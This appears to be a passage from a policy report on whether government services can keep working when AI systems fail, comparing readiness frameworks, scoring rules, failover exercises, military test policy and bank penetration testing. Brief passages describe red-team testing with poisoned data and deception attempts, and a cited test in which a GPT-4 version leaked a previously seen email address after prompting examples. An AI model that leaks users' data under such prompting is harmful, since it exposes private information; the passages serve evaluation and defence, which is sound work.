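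Several agencies updated their own inventories around the April 2026 deadline, so the combined figures probably understate what the agencies have now reported. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Veterans Affairs filled in every risk-management field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The Department of Energy relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements.

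Even complete answers would reveal little about whether work could continue without the AI. An agency could report an established fail-safe whether it had 150 trained caseworkers ready to take over or only an automatic switch that turned the AI off. OMB's form has no field for how many people could do the work by hand, how much they could process in a day or when they last practised.

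## Frameworks that score readiness and resilience

Researchers have proposed fuller assessments than a multiple-choice question about fail-safes. Four recent ones differ mainly in what they examine: a military AI system, the institution that will use a system, a model's treatment of different groups of people, and a service's dependence on AI.

An invented case shows how far their results can diverge. The benefits agency plans to put an enquiry assistant on its website to answer 2,000 questions a day, in English and Spanish, about payments and forms. The assistant will also flag urgent questions for staff, such as those from people who can't afford food. The agency knows the following about its plan:

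- The assistant answered 96% of test questions correctly, against a target of 95%.
- It runs on one supplier's model, and a security official has signed its ATO.
- When it opens, the agency will cut its contact centre from 80 people to 20, who can answer 600 questions a day between them.
- Those 20 have had no training with the assistant and have never practised taking over from it.
- The money for it runs out after a year.
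- The agency's lawyers have not decided whether it may store claimants' conversations.

### Gates for military AI

US agencies often rate the maturity of a new technology using Technology Readiness Levels, which GAO's *Appendix VIII* calls the most common measure of this kind. The scale runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has worked successfully in operation. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A model could reach level 7 because a prototype worked in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

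The framework is meant to help commanders and acquisition officials decide whether an AI system is ready to deploy. It keeps the idea of staged milestones and adds five criteria that a system must meet before it can advance.

| Criterion | What the assessor checks | Possible evidence | The enquiry assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | It keeps to its users' goals, rules and law | Attempts to provoke forbidden behaviour | Never revealed another claimant's file |
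| Justified confidence | Test results give good reason to trust it | Error rates, stress tests | 96% correct |
| Governance | People oversee it throughout its life | Audits, named owners, an off switch | Has an owner, logs and an off switch |
| Data readiness | The data match the conditions of use | Coverage of training and test data | Tested on real questions in both languages |
| Human readiness | Users understand it and can step in | Training records, exercises | No training or practice |

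An assessor using the framework decides whether the system meets a minimum standard on each criterion, but does not calculate an overall score. Browne and Bailey leave the standards unspecified because the tolerable risk depends on how the system is used. A 5% error rate might be acceptable in a tool that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon. They prefer an independent team to make the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic about their own systems.

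The enquiry assistant passes four gates and fails on human readiness, so it is not ready. An organisation with an urgent need could still deploy a system that only partly meets a criterion, if it knows about the shortfall and acts to reduce the risk. Other failures, for example on alignment, should stop deployment until someone corrects them.

These gates cover only part of resilience. Governance includes a fallback or "kill switch", and human readiness includes the ability to shut the system down, but neither requires enough people to do the work afterwards. If the agency trained its 20 remaining staff to use the assistant and switch it off, it could pass all five gates and still leave 1,400 of each day's 2,000 questions unanswered during a shutdown.

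### The institution that receives the system

In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) present Institutional Alignment Readiness, a framework that assesses the institution that will use a model and leaves the model itself to other tests. They work at the AI research centre of the Philippine Department of Education, and the framework grew out of two projects in an unnamed national school system.

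One project estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to find those who may need help. Within two months, the team had collected data at a school and built an early model. Extending the data collection to other schools took more than six months longer, because the team needed approval and access at each site and had to work around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have used the system. Wider use depends on more representative data, qualified people to whom schools can refer children, and agreement on how units may share health-related data.

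The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of difficulty. It replaced an earlier project that had failed because the necessary data did not exist. Before wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a way to avoid stigmatising labels, a formal referral route and a plan for continuing the project when leaders changed. The project was still a limited pilot when Legara and colleagues wrote about it.

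From these cases they derived five dimensions:

- **institutional and operational compatibility**, such as a clear route to approval, trained operators and a fit with frontline work;
- **data ecosystem maturity**, or access to representative data on the necessary scale;
- **human oversight capacity**, meaning qualified reviewers who can overrule the system and refer people for help;
- **fiscal sustainability**, which requires money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot;
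- **regulatory alignment readiness**, including a legal basis for using the data and a way for people to challenge the results.

The dimensions can depend on one another. In the photograph project, the team had to establish a legal basis for sharing the data before it could collect a representative set.

Legara and colleagues deliberately give no score, weights or cut-offs. A team decides whether each shortfall should block deployment, limit its scope or only be monitored. The team then places the system at one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment.

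The undecided legal question could block deployment of the enquiry assistant altogether. Even after the lawyers had settled it, the agency would have reason to limit the assistant to a pilot because staff haven't been trained. It might send the assistant 500 questions a day and keep all 80 people in the contact centre until it had the results. It could monitor the budget during the pilot, but would need a longer funding commitment before opening the service fully.

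The framework does not assess the supplier. Legara and colleagues propose a companion assessment of whether a supplier can maintain a system, respond to incidents and retrain the model, but have not yet developed it. An agency could therefore be rated ready for broader deployment without having a plan for the supplier's collapse.

### A score for deployment

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, converts measurements of fairness into a number and a recommended state of deployment. The method suits systems that make a yes-or-no decision by comparing a score with a threshold, as the enquiry assistant does when it flags a question as urgent. It has four inputs:

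- FDI, the extent to which different measures of fairness disagree about the system;
- ΔFPR, the gap between groups in false positives, which here are ordinary questions flagged as urgent;
- ΔFNR, the gap between groups in false negatives, which here are urgent questions missed;
- TSZ, the rate at which FDI changes when someone moves the threshold.

The Deployment Assurance Score (DAS) is a weighted average:

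DAS = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ)

where the four weights add up to 1. A higher score means more confidence in continued use. The possible states are deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance and blocked.

Suppose the assistant wrongly flags 6% of ordinary questions in English and 10% in Spanish, and misses 8% of urgent questions in English and 26% in Spanish. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.18. If FDI is 0.30, TSZ is 0.20 and all four weights are equal, the score is

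(0.70 + 0.96 + 0.82 + 0.80) ÷ 4 = 0.82

That is higher than any score in Alsayed's own experiment, which compared three versions of a face-recognition model. Two had been retrained, one on more balanced groups of images and one with focal loss, a method that gives more weight to difficult examples.

| Version | Published score | Score with equal weights | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
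| Balanced images | 0.71 | 0.67 | Restricted |
| Focal loss | 0.52 | 0.50 | Reassessment required |

Alsayed chose the weights by judgement and does not publish them. Any weights that give the original model its published score of 0.48 can give the version with balanced images about 0.68 at most, but that version's published score is 0.71. Either the weights changed between models, which would make the scores hard to compare, or the published figures contain an error. There are also no published cut-offs for turning a score into a state, so it's unclear what the agency should do with its 0.82.

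The choice of inputs is a more serious problem for measuring resilience. The assistant's score would stay at 0.82 if the supplier went bankrupt or all the contact centre staff resigned. The inputs also exclude overall accuracy, so a system that failed every group equally often could get a perfect score. Even the best of the three face-recognition models had an average false negative rate of 40%.

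The method's most useful feature is that it links a measurement to a decision. Alsayed also has the assessor recalculate the score after each repair. The gain was 0.23 for the balanced images and only 0.04 for focal loss. An agency could keep that procedure and use different inputs, such as the share of enquiries that staff answer correctly during an outage.

### Tiers of dependence on AI

Shelby's AI Resilience Framework, written for finance, is the only one of the four designed around losing the AI. A firm first lists every AI component that each important service uses, including any inside purchased products. It then classifies each component by criticality, which is how badly its failure would threaten the service's impact tolerance, and by substitutability. Shelby uses three classes of substitutability:

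- **substitutable**, if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and delay;
- **degradable**, if the service could continue within its tolerance in a reduced or manual form;
- **irreducible**, if there is no workable fallback.

The combination gives a tier, which determines how much work the firm should do.

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
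|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Plan an exit, inform the board and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback and set a tolerance for working without the AI |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch for it becoming critical |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

The next two steps apply Shelby's limits on wrong answers and requirement for staffed fallbacks. In the last step, the firm examines each supplier across all its services. Shelby gives the example of a supplier whose model runs a customer-service assistant, several office tools and a document checker. It might be that none of these uses is critical on its own, but losing the supplier would disrupt them all at once.

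Shelby's customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 because the firm has a contact centre that can take over. The benefits agency's enquiry assistant could belong in Tier 1 even though staff can also take over its work. If the assistant failed for a week, staff would answer 600 questions on the first day and need another 2.3 days to answer the 1,400 left waiting. If the agency's impact tolerance were two working days for any answer, the service would exceed it, making the assistant irreducible and placing it in Tier 1.

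If the tolerance covered only urgent questions, and there were 400 a day, the 20 staff could answer them all. The assistant would then be in Tier 2, provided staff could find the urgent questions without its flags. Two careful assessors could therefore choose different tiers for the same assistant if the agency had not defined its tolerance.

A government would have to adjust the framework's limits on disruption to reflect any legal duty to pay benefits on time and the fact that claimants can't get them from another agency. It would also have to extend the test of substitutability to cover how quickly an agency could buy a second model and get it authorised.

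Shelby also relies on British institutions that other governments may lack. In British finance, named senior managers answer for important services, and the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. A US agency would have to make someone, perhaps the head of claims, accountable for keeping the enquiry service running. A central body such as OMB or GSA would have to compare agencies' plans to find suppliers that too many of them depend on. Shelby says the framework's suitability outside Britain and Europe still needs examination.

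### Resilience in the Eticas taxonomy

Auditors are also still working out how to assess resilience. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, whose company Eticas sells AI audits, list Operational Resilience as a sub-group of Reliability in their risk taxonomy. It covers recovery, graceful degradation and continued function after a disruption. They separate it from the accuracy and consistency of outputs because checking that a system fails safely requires different methods from checking that it works correctly.

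The company labels the sub-group "emerging", meaning it is still in development, and leaves it out of the public version of the taxonomy. The sub-group has no tests yet, so an auditor could use it to name the enquiry assistant's weakness but not to grade that weakness. The company has worked on more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors, and its most developed categories are those that came up repeatedly in its audits. That suggests, though it does not prove, that few clients have asked it to test resilience.

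### How the scores combine

Suppose an assessor decides to put numbers on Browne and Bailey's criteria, which they do not do themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the enquiry assistant gets 4 for alignment, justified confidence, governance and data readiness, and 1 for human readiness. The average is

(4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 5 = 3.4

A weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest score, gives 1. The choice of rule can reverse the order of two systems:

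| System | Scores | Average | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry assistant | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Moderate on everything | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Poor on everything | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

Averaging the scores lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, but better test data can't make up for having nobody who knows how to turn the assistant off. Averaging can also encourage an agency to spend money in the wrong place, because raising the four good scores to 5 would lift the average to 4.2 even if the agency trained nobody.

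Leaving out a criterion can hide a weakness too. *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets* (2026) averages attributes with equal weight and excludes any that do not apply. If the benefits agency marked human readiness "not applicable", the assistant's average would rise from 3.4 to 4.0. The construction framework records how many attributes the assessor counted, which at least lets a reader notice the omission.

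The weakest-link rule has its own faults. It gives the enquiry assistant the same result as a system that is poor on everything, although the assistant would be much easier to fix. It is also sensitive to rating errors. If a system deserves 4 on all five criteria and each rating has an independent one-in-ten chance of being too low, the overall result will be too low 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten criteria, the figure is 65%.

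Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a model by its worst test result but keep some detail from the other tests. Their worked example uses published results on how often an old version of GPT-4 revealed an email address seen earlier in the conversation. It never did so without encouragement, but did so 51% of the time after one example of such a leak and 84% after three. These results rate 1, 4 and 5 on their severity scale. The average is 3.3, but the model gets the bottom grade, E, with a note that the problem is systemic because more than one test went badly.

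Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, also use a minimum rule, in software that reads a description of an AI project and assigns a readiness level from 1 to 9. One language model judges how realistic the testing was, and six others look for particular weaknesses, each of which can cap the level. For a thesis on detecting tomatoes, a single model gave level 5. The panel found an admission that the validation data were unbalanced and lowered the level to 4.

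The software ignores anything that the description doesn't mention, to stop the models from inventing weaknesses. If a report on the enquiry assistant left out its fallback, the contact centre, the omission would not affect the assistant's level. An official deciding whether to approve a service should instead treat missing evidence as a gap.

The right rule for combining scores depends on whether strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. Legara and colleagues call each of their five dimensions "independently necessary", which suggests a weakest-link rule, but they also say that two cases can't justify such a rule. Their compromise, in which a weakness may limit a deployment without stopping it, makes sense for the enquiry assistant. An agency that wants a single overall score should publish the five dimension scores beside it, with the lowest marked.

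### Use, agreement and prediction

The four frameworks have little record of practical use. Browne and Bailey report no trial on a real system. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) applied an earlier version of their framework to hypothetical systems and found that many with high Technology Readiness Levels fell short on the AI criteria. Shelby's three examples are invented. Alsayed tested one face-recognition model and two retrained versions of it on one dataset, and discussed health care without running a new experiment.

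Legara and colleagues have the best practical evidence, because two real projects stalled for the reasons they describe. But they derived their framework's dimensions from those projects, so the projects cannot serve as an independent test of it. They acknowledge that other teams need to try the framework in other sectors and countries.

A useful score should also vary little between assessors. None of the four papers tests this. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) proposes a resilience rating for software businesses and states that nobody has validated it. The paper recommends having independent assessors rate the same company and measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa.

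Kappa allows for agreement by chance. Suppose two assessors each judge 50 services, each call 40 of them ready, and agree on 40. Agreement of 80% sounds good, but two people who called 80% of services ready at random would agree 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore

(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

The assessors have achieved only 38% of the possible improvement on chance.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of scale greatly affects readiness ratings. Vasquez and colleagues had the same language model assess ten graduate theses in four ways. The average level ranged from 4.5 to 6.2 depending on the method, and one thesis got 4 on two of the scales and 7 on another. They could not tell which results were right because no dataset of correct readiness levels exists. They also cite an earlier AI assistant that matched experts' ratings exactly for four of eight prototypes and was off by one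 level for another three.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) averages ratings from a panel, but nobody kept the individual ratings, so agreement among the panel can't be checked. It also warns of a halo effect, in which assessors who like a product rate it highly on everything. Very consistent scores across dimensions can be a sign of this. By contrast, *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) treats consistency within its readiness index as support for the index. Because high consistency can mean either, resilience assessors should be wary of it. A service can be excellent in other respects and still have no fallback.

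The school study relates readiness to an outcome, students' knowledge of AI, but not to whether any system failed. No published study compares any of the four frameworks' results with later failures. If 10% of high-scoring services and 20% of low-scoring ones suffered a serious disruption in a year, such a study would need about 160 services in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided 5% test. The federal inventory lists enough high-impact AI uses for this, if most of them go into operation.

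Even an accurate score could appear to fail this test if agencies responded to low scores by training staff and adding fallbacks, because the low-scoring services might then have no more disruptions than the others. Researchers would have to record what each agency changed after its assessment.

### Using a checklist before validating it

One possible defence of these frameworks is that a checklist can improve a decision before anyone has shown that it measures anything. Browne and Bailey say their list is useful because it forces managers to document how they have dealt with problems they might otherwise overlook. Legara and colleagues want teams to raise questions about staff, money and law before a pilot begins, because a project becomes politically harder to reverse once an institution has committed resources to it. In Britain, the NHS's *Shaping safer AI adoption* similarly presents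 a checklist as a practical way for care providers to find and close gaps in their safeguards, and invited comments on the project until the end of May 2026.

This is a good defence of the questions. If an assessor asks who will answer 2,000 enquiries when the assistant fails, and the head of claims realises that 20 people would have to, the agency can postpone the staff cuts. It can do so even if assessors would disagree about whether to rate human readiness 1 or 2.

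The scores are much harder to defend. A minister who sees an average score of 3.4 out of 5 may think the service is in fair condition, and an agency that needs a 3 for approval will learn how to get that score. Browne and Bailey concede that formal governance can become mere "box-checking". Until there is evidence that different assessors give similar scores and that low scores precede failures, agencies have little reason to make a score a condition of approval or to rank services by it.

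The claim that checklists improve decisions also needs evidence, but it is easier to test. An agency could give 20 teams the same deployment plan with a hidden flaw, such as a fallback that relies on staff who are about to leave, and give only ten of the teams the checklist. If nine of the teams with the checklist found the flaw and only three of the others did, the agency would have good reason to use the checklist. It would still need to test the service directly to find out whether the 20 people in the contact centre could cope.

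## Tests and exercises that measure resilience directly

The most direct way to find out whether staff could cope without an AI system is to take it away and count the work they complete. Military testers and European banks already deliberately disrupt or attack their own systems, and a public agency can use much of the same method.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the benefits agency wants to know whether it could keep writing to claimants in hardship if its drafting assistant failed. It could find out in six steps, illustrated here with invented figures.

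1. Choose a service that the public would miss. The agency picks hardship letters, which make up about 60 of the 500 letters it sends each day.
2. Set the tolerance before the exercise, so that nobody can move the pass mark afterwards. The agency keeps its existing limits: no claimant in hardship waits more than ten working days, and no more than one letter in a hundred states the wrong amount.
3. Measure an ordinary week. Otherwise the agency can't tell whether mistakes during the exercise came from losing the assistant.
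4. Appoint controllers, a few people who know the date, cause the disruption and can stop it. They will stop if any hardship letter reaches its eighth working day. They also read every letter before it goes out and correct mistakes without telling the caseworkers.
5. Cause the disruption. In March the controllers block the connection to the model at nine on a Tuesday morning and restore it three working days later. In June they leave the assistant running but put last year's payment table in its search index.
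6. Record what happens.

As in an attack test, the controllers record the time to detect the problem and the share of work completed correctly and on time. They also record how long after detection it takes staff to start working without the faulty component (the time to switch), and how long after normal service returns it takes them to clear the backlog or correct the errors (the time to recover).

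| Measure | March: model withdrawn | June: old payment table |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 25 minutes | 2 working days |
| Time to switch | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Hardship letters completed | 165 of 180 (92%) | 138 of 180 (77%) |
| Time to recover | 10 working days | 1 working day |

In March, six of the 180 letters went out a day late, and nobody waited more than ten days. But nine of the 174 letters that staff sent on schedule, about 5%, stated the wrong amount, so the service exceeded its tolerance. The caseworkers were out of practice at calculating payments.

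They also lost half of the first day because the letter templates were stored on the assistant's web page. They can write 200 letters a day by hand, so in three days they finished 500 of the 1,500 due. The restored service can handle only 100 extra letters a day, so it takes ten working days to clear the other 1,000. The agency could copy the templates somewhere else that afternoon, but fixing the arithmetic would take regular practice.

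In June the assistant kept answering, and a supervisor did not notice the wrong amounts until the end of the second day. By then the controllers had quietly corrected 42 hardship letters. In a real incident those letters would have reached claimants, and staff would have needed to recheck all 1,000 letters sent over the two days. An agency that had practised only for the model becoming unavailable would not have discovered this weakness.

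### The US military's manual for testing AI

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets rules for operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. An operational test checks whether real users can perform a system's intended task in realistic conditions. A live fire test examines whether the system survives attack.

Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the data used to build the model. It must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include situations absent from the training data. Otherwise developers could tune the model to the test, as the benefits agency's supplier could if the assistant were tested on a fixed list of letters.

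The manual treats the model and its users as one system. Testers check whether users can predict what the AI will do, recognise unexpected behaviour, and react in time to protect the mission. Survivability tests must include poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model. Where a real failure would be dangerous, testers combine live equipment with simulation to see how the system performs when degraded.

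Testing continues after deployment. The programme manager sets the criteria that trigger new tests, and the test organisations support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the AI, and a return to "prior versions or safer modes" if it performs badly. They must also make it possible to quickly detect when incoming data have drifted from what the model was built for.

Each programme sets its own performance levels. The manual's procedures do not include a test of how much of the mission a unit can complete without the AI, although the manual relies on companion manuals for much of the general method. A unit could therefore test its AI thoroughly and still not know how well the unit would perform if the AI were removed.

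The more serious gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test methods are most mature there. So it covers software that recognises vehicles in photographs, but not a language model that summarises intelligence reports. The department promised to extend the manual when test methods for other kinds of AI matured. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list, still showed no change to the manual in July 2026.

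The military's language models still undergo some testing despite the exclusion. Cloud providers and the Department of Defense were testing new versions of Claude before operational use, according to the court order in Anthropic's case. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also covers developmental testing, which is done to find faults while engineers are still building a system. But the rules for independent tests with real users do not yet cover language models, the kind of AI that government staff use most.

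### What the testing office has published

The manual comes from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to report independently on whether weapons work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, summarises its evaluations for the year to September 2025. The figures cover military systems of every kind and do not separate those that use AI.

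| Question | Result in fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system do its job (effectiveness)? | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Was it reliable and usable enough (suitability)? | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Did it survive attack (survivability)? | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The table counts only outright passes, and some of the other systems passed in part. The yearly numbers are too small to show a trend, but over nine years nearly half of the systems that DOT&E could judge were not fully effective in realistic tests. That is a good reason not to infer readiness from approvals and laboratory results.

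DOT&E also judged the tests themselves, rating 16 of 26 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. Some tests took place in unrealistic conditions or under safety restrictions. Others left out networks that were off-limits to simulated cyberattacks, so their results do not cover those networks.

The report contains a promise to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals. DOT&E wants to combine tests by contractors, developers and independent testers to save time, and to use data from the early operation of new software. This could suit AI models that change every few months, but it could also make independent judgement harder because the people who built a system would supply more of the evidence about it.

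### The cuts of May 2025

DOT&E had lost much of its staff by the time it made these plans. Pete Hegseth ordered its immediate reorganisation in a memorandum of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

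The order cut the Pentagon's testing office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO later counted authorised posts, including vacant ones, and found that civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30 (Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The number had risen to 45 by January 2026. One of the two directorates that disappeared had handled emerging technologies.

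GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the fall came from programmes finishing testing, merging or being cancelled, rather than from the cuts. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, often in fields they did not know well. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but did not identify a case of this happening.

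The reorganisation also disrupted DOT&E's own work. It ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that managed the raw test data. DOT&E had depended on this one supplier and had no fallback ready. Senator Warren's office (2026), in a critical letter that quotes GAO, reports that DOT&E staff lacked access to the data for about two months.

Hegseth defended the general policy in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Defense News reported. Soldiers can die if a useful system is delayed or a faulty one is fielded too early. But faster delivery reduces operational risk only if the system works, and independent testing is one of the main ways to find out whether it does.

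GAO had already suggested how to make testing faster. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on test policy, including involving testers early, testing in repeated short rounds and collecting users' views throughout. According to GAO, the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office reported in August 2026 that the department had not yet acted on any of them.

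### GAO on responsible AI in defence

A different office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), oversees how the US military uses AI day to day. It leads work on "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department's security guide for AI also left performance thresholds blank for the CDAO's chief and system owners to set.

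GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, found problems with staffing and coordination. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished by April.

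The council that coordinates this work across the military did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter to define who does what or how often it must meet.

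GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the AI's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. GAO warns that the ten cases can't represent the 378 uses the department had reported by February 2026. The answers about monitoring describe plans, so they don't show that the seven would notice a failure.

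Outside testers may struggle to fill the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms, and that the Marine Corps had no Responsible AI tools on classified systems. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but GAO still listed both as open in late October.

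### Britain's independent reviews

British government departments used to assess their own cyber security. To get better evidence, Britain launched a scheme called GovAssure in 2023. Departments still assess themselves first, against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, but an independent reviewer then checks their answers. The reviews cover the IT systems behind essential government services.

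The National Audit Office (NAO)'s *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reported in January 2025 that GovAssure had assessed 58 critical systems by August 2024 and found significant gaps in their resilience. Several basic safeguards were poorly developed, including keeping track of equipment and software, monitoring for attacks and planning how to respond to them, according to the NAO's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Departments were also using at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were.

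The 58 were general IT systems, so the results do not show how resilient the British government's AI is. An AI assistant may still depend on such systems. If it reads case files from an old database that nobody monitors for intruders, having a second model supplier won't protect those files.

The National Audit Office used a wider count, in which the first year of GovAssure covered 72 systems in 35 departments. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary hearing followed the audit. The detailed findings describe systems as they were more than two years ago, and some departments may have fixed the faults since.

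GovAssure improves on self-assessment because a department has a reason to judge itself kindly. But a reviewer who finds a good response plan still doesn't know whether staff could carry it out. The reviewer could also ask for the results of the department's last exercise, and treat a plan that nobody has practised as unproven.

### Testing banks by attacking them

Financial regulators in the European Union go further and require some firms to let testers attack their systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, calls this threat-led penetration testing. Authorities select the firms, usually those whose failure would matter most. Each firm must undergo a test at least every three years unless its supervisor changes the interval.

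The test covers several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and takes place on its live systems. A small control team inside the firm manages the test in secret. Specialists first study which attackers might target the firm and how they operate. A red team then imitates those attackers for at least 12 weeks, without the firm's ordinary defenders knowing that it is a test. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can help it so that the later stages still get tested.

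After the test, attackers and defenders review the events together to find out what the defenders missed. The firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses and sends its supervisor a summary. If the test met the requirements, the authority issues an attestation, which other authorities can accept. The attestation confirms that the test was done properly, so a firm can receive it even if the test exposed serious faults.

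The benefits agency could copy the secrecy, the use of live systems and the long attack. Banks that share a technology company can also run a single joint test of it, led by one of them. Agencies that rent the same model could do the same, and might discover that their second supplier doesn't have enough spare capacity for all of them.

A test every three years is too infrequent for AI. If attackers' abilities keep doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, they will double more than seven times between tests. A penetration test also measures performance under attack and might never check whether the agency can work without the model. The EU law covers this separately by requiring firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, and an agency would likewise need both kinds of test.

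### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agency's engineers test the software that switches to a second model. They cut off the first model 300 times and the switch works every time. If it really failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but cannot conclude that it is zero. In general, after n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

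1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Whether the trials are independent matters a great deal. If the engineers ran the 300 trials in ten batches, with the same settings and light overnight traffic throughout each batch, the trials might provide little more evidence than ten independent ones. The failure rate could then be as high as 26%.

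Small samples are the biggest problem for whole-service exercises. The 174 letters that staff sent on schedule in March give a fair idea of how accurately they write by hand, but amount to only one trial of whether the agency can organise itself without the assistant. An agency that held such an exercise every quarter and passed every time would have 12 clean results after three years, and would need 75 years to reach 300. So it makes sense to use automated trials to estimate failure rates, and large exercises mainly to find faults such as missing templates.

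The limit applies only to the conditions in the test. Three hundred successful switches on quiet nights are weak evidence that a switch will work on a busy Monday when nine other agencies are switching to the same supplier. The agency also has to retest the second model's letters whenever the supplier replaces that model.

### Cost and danger

The usual complaint about exercises is that they take staff away from their work. The cost depends heavily on the form of the exercise. These are possible figures for the benefits agency:

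| Exercise | Staff-days | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people talk through the plan for half a day | 4 | Whether anything in the plan works |
| Two engineers break a test copy of the system for three days | 6 | How caseworkers would react |
| Two caseworkers and a controller work without the assistant for a day | 3 | The backlog, and faults that appear only when everyone switches |
| Ten caseworkers and five controllers run the full three-day exercise | 45 | Disruptions longer than three days |

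The agency could start with the versions that take less staff time and fix the problems they reveal. A full exercise that fails in the first ten minutes because nobody can log in to the case files would waste most of its 45 staff-days. The smaller versions can't replace the full exercise, though, because talking through the plan would probably not have shown that caseworkers now get one payment in 20 wrong.

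A three-day exercise may not be worthwhile for a minor service. For example, a licensing office whose customers can wait a week for a booking has little to gain from running one on its chatbot. The office still needs to check how long it would take to replace the chatbot if the supplier closed permanently, but it can do that mostly by phone.

More seriously, a live exercise can harm the people it is supposed to protect. The controllers' checks and the stopping rule reduce this risk, as does holding the first exercise in a quiet month. But an impact tolerance has to hold at peak times, so success in a quiet month is only limited evidence that the agency can meet it. The agency could repeat the exercise in a busier month after fixing the faults found in the first.

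Some systems are too dangerous to disrupt while people depend on them. A hospital, for example, should not corrupt the inputs to an AI that is monitoring patients in intensive care, but it could run the test in a training room with staff and recorded data. The military manual similarly uses simulation for dangerous conditions. Simulations need to be checked against reality, and in fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected one test plan and one wider test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to do this.

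### Secrecy and attackers who adapt

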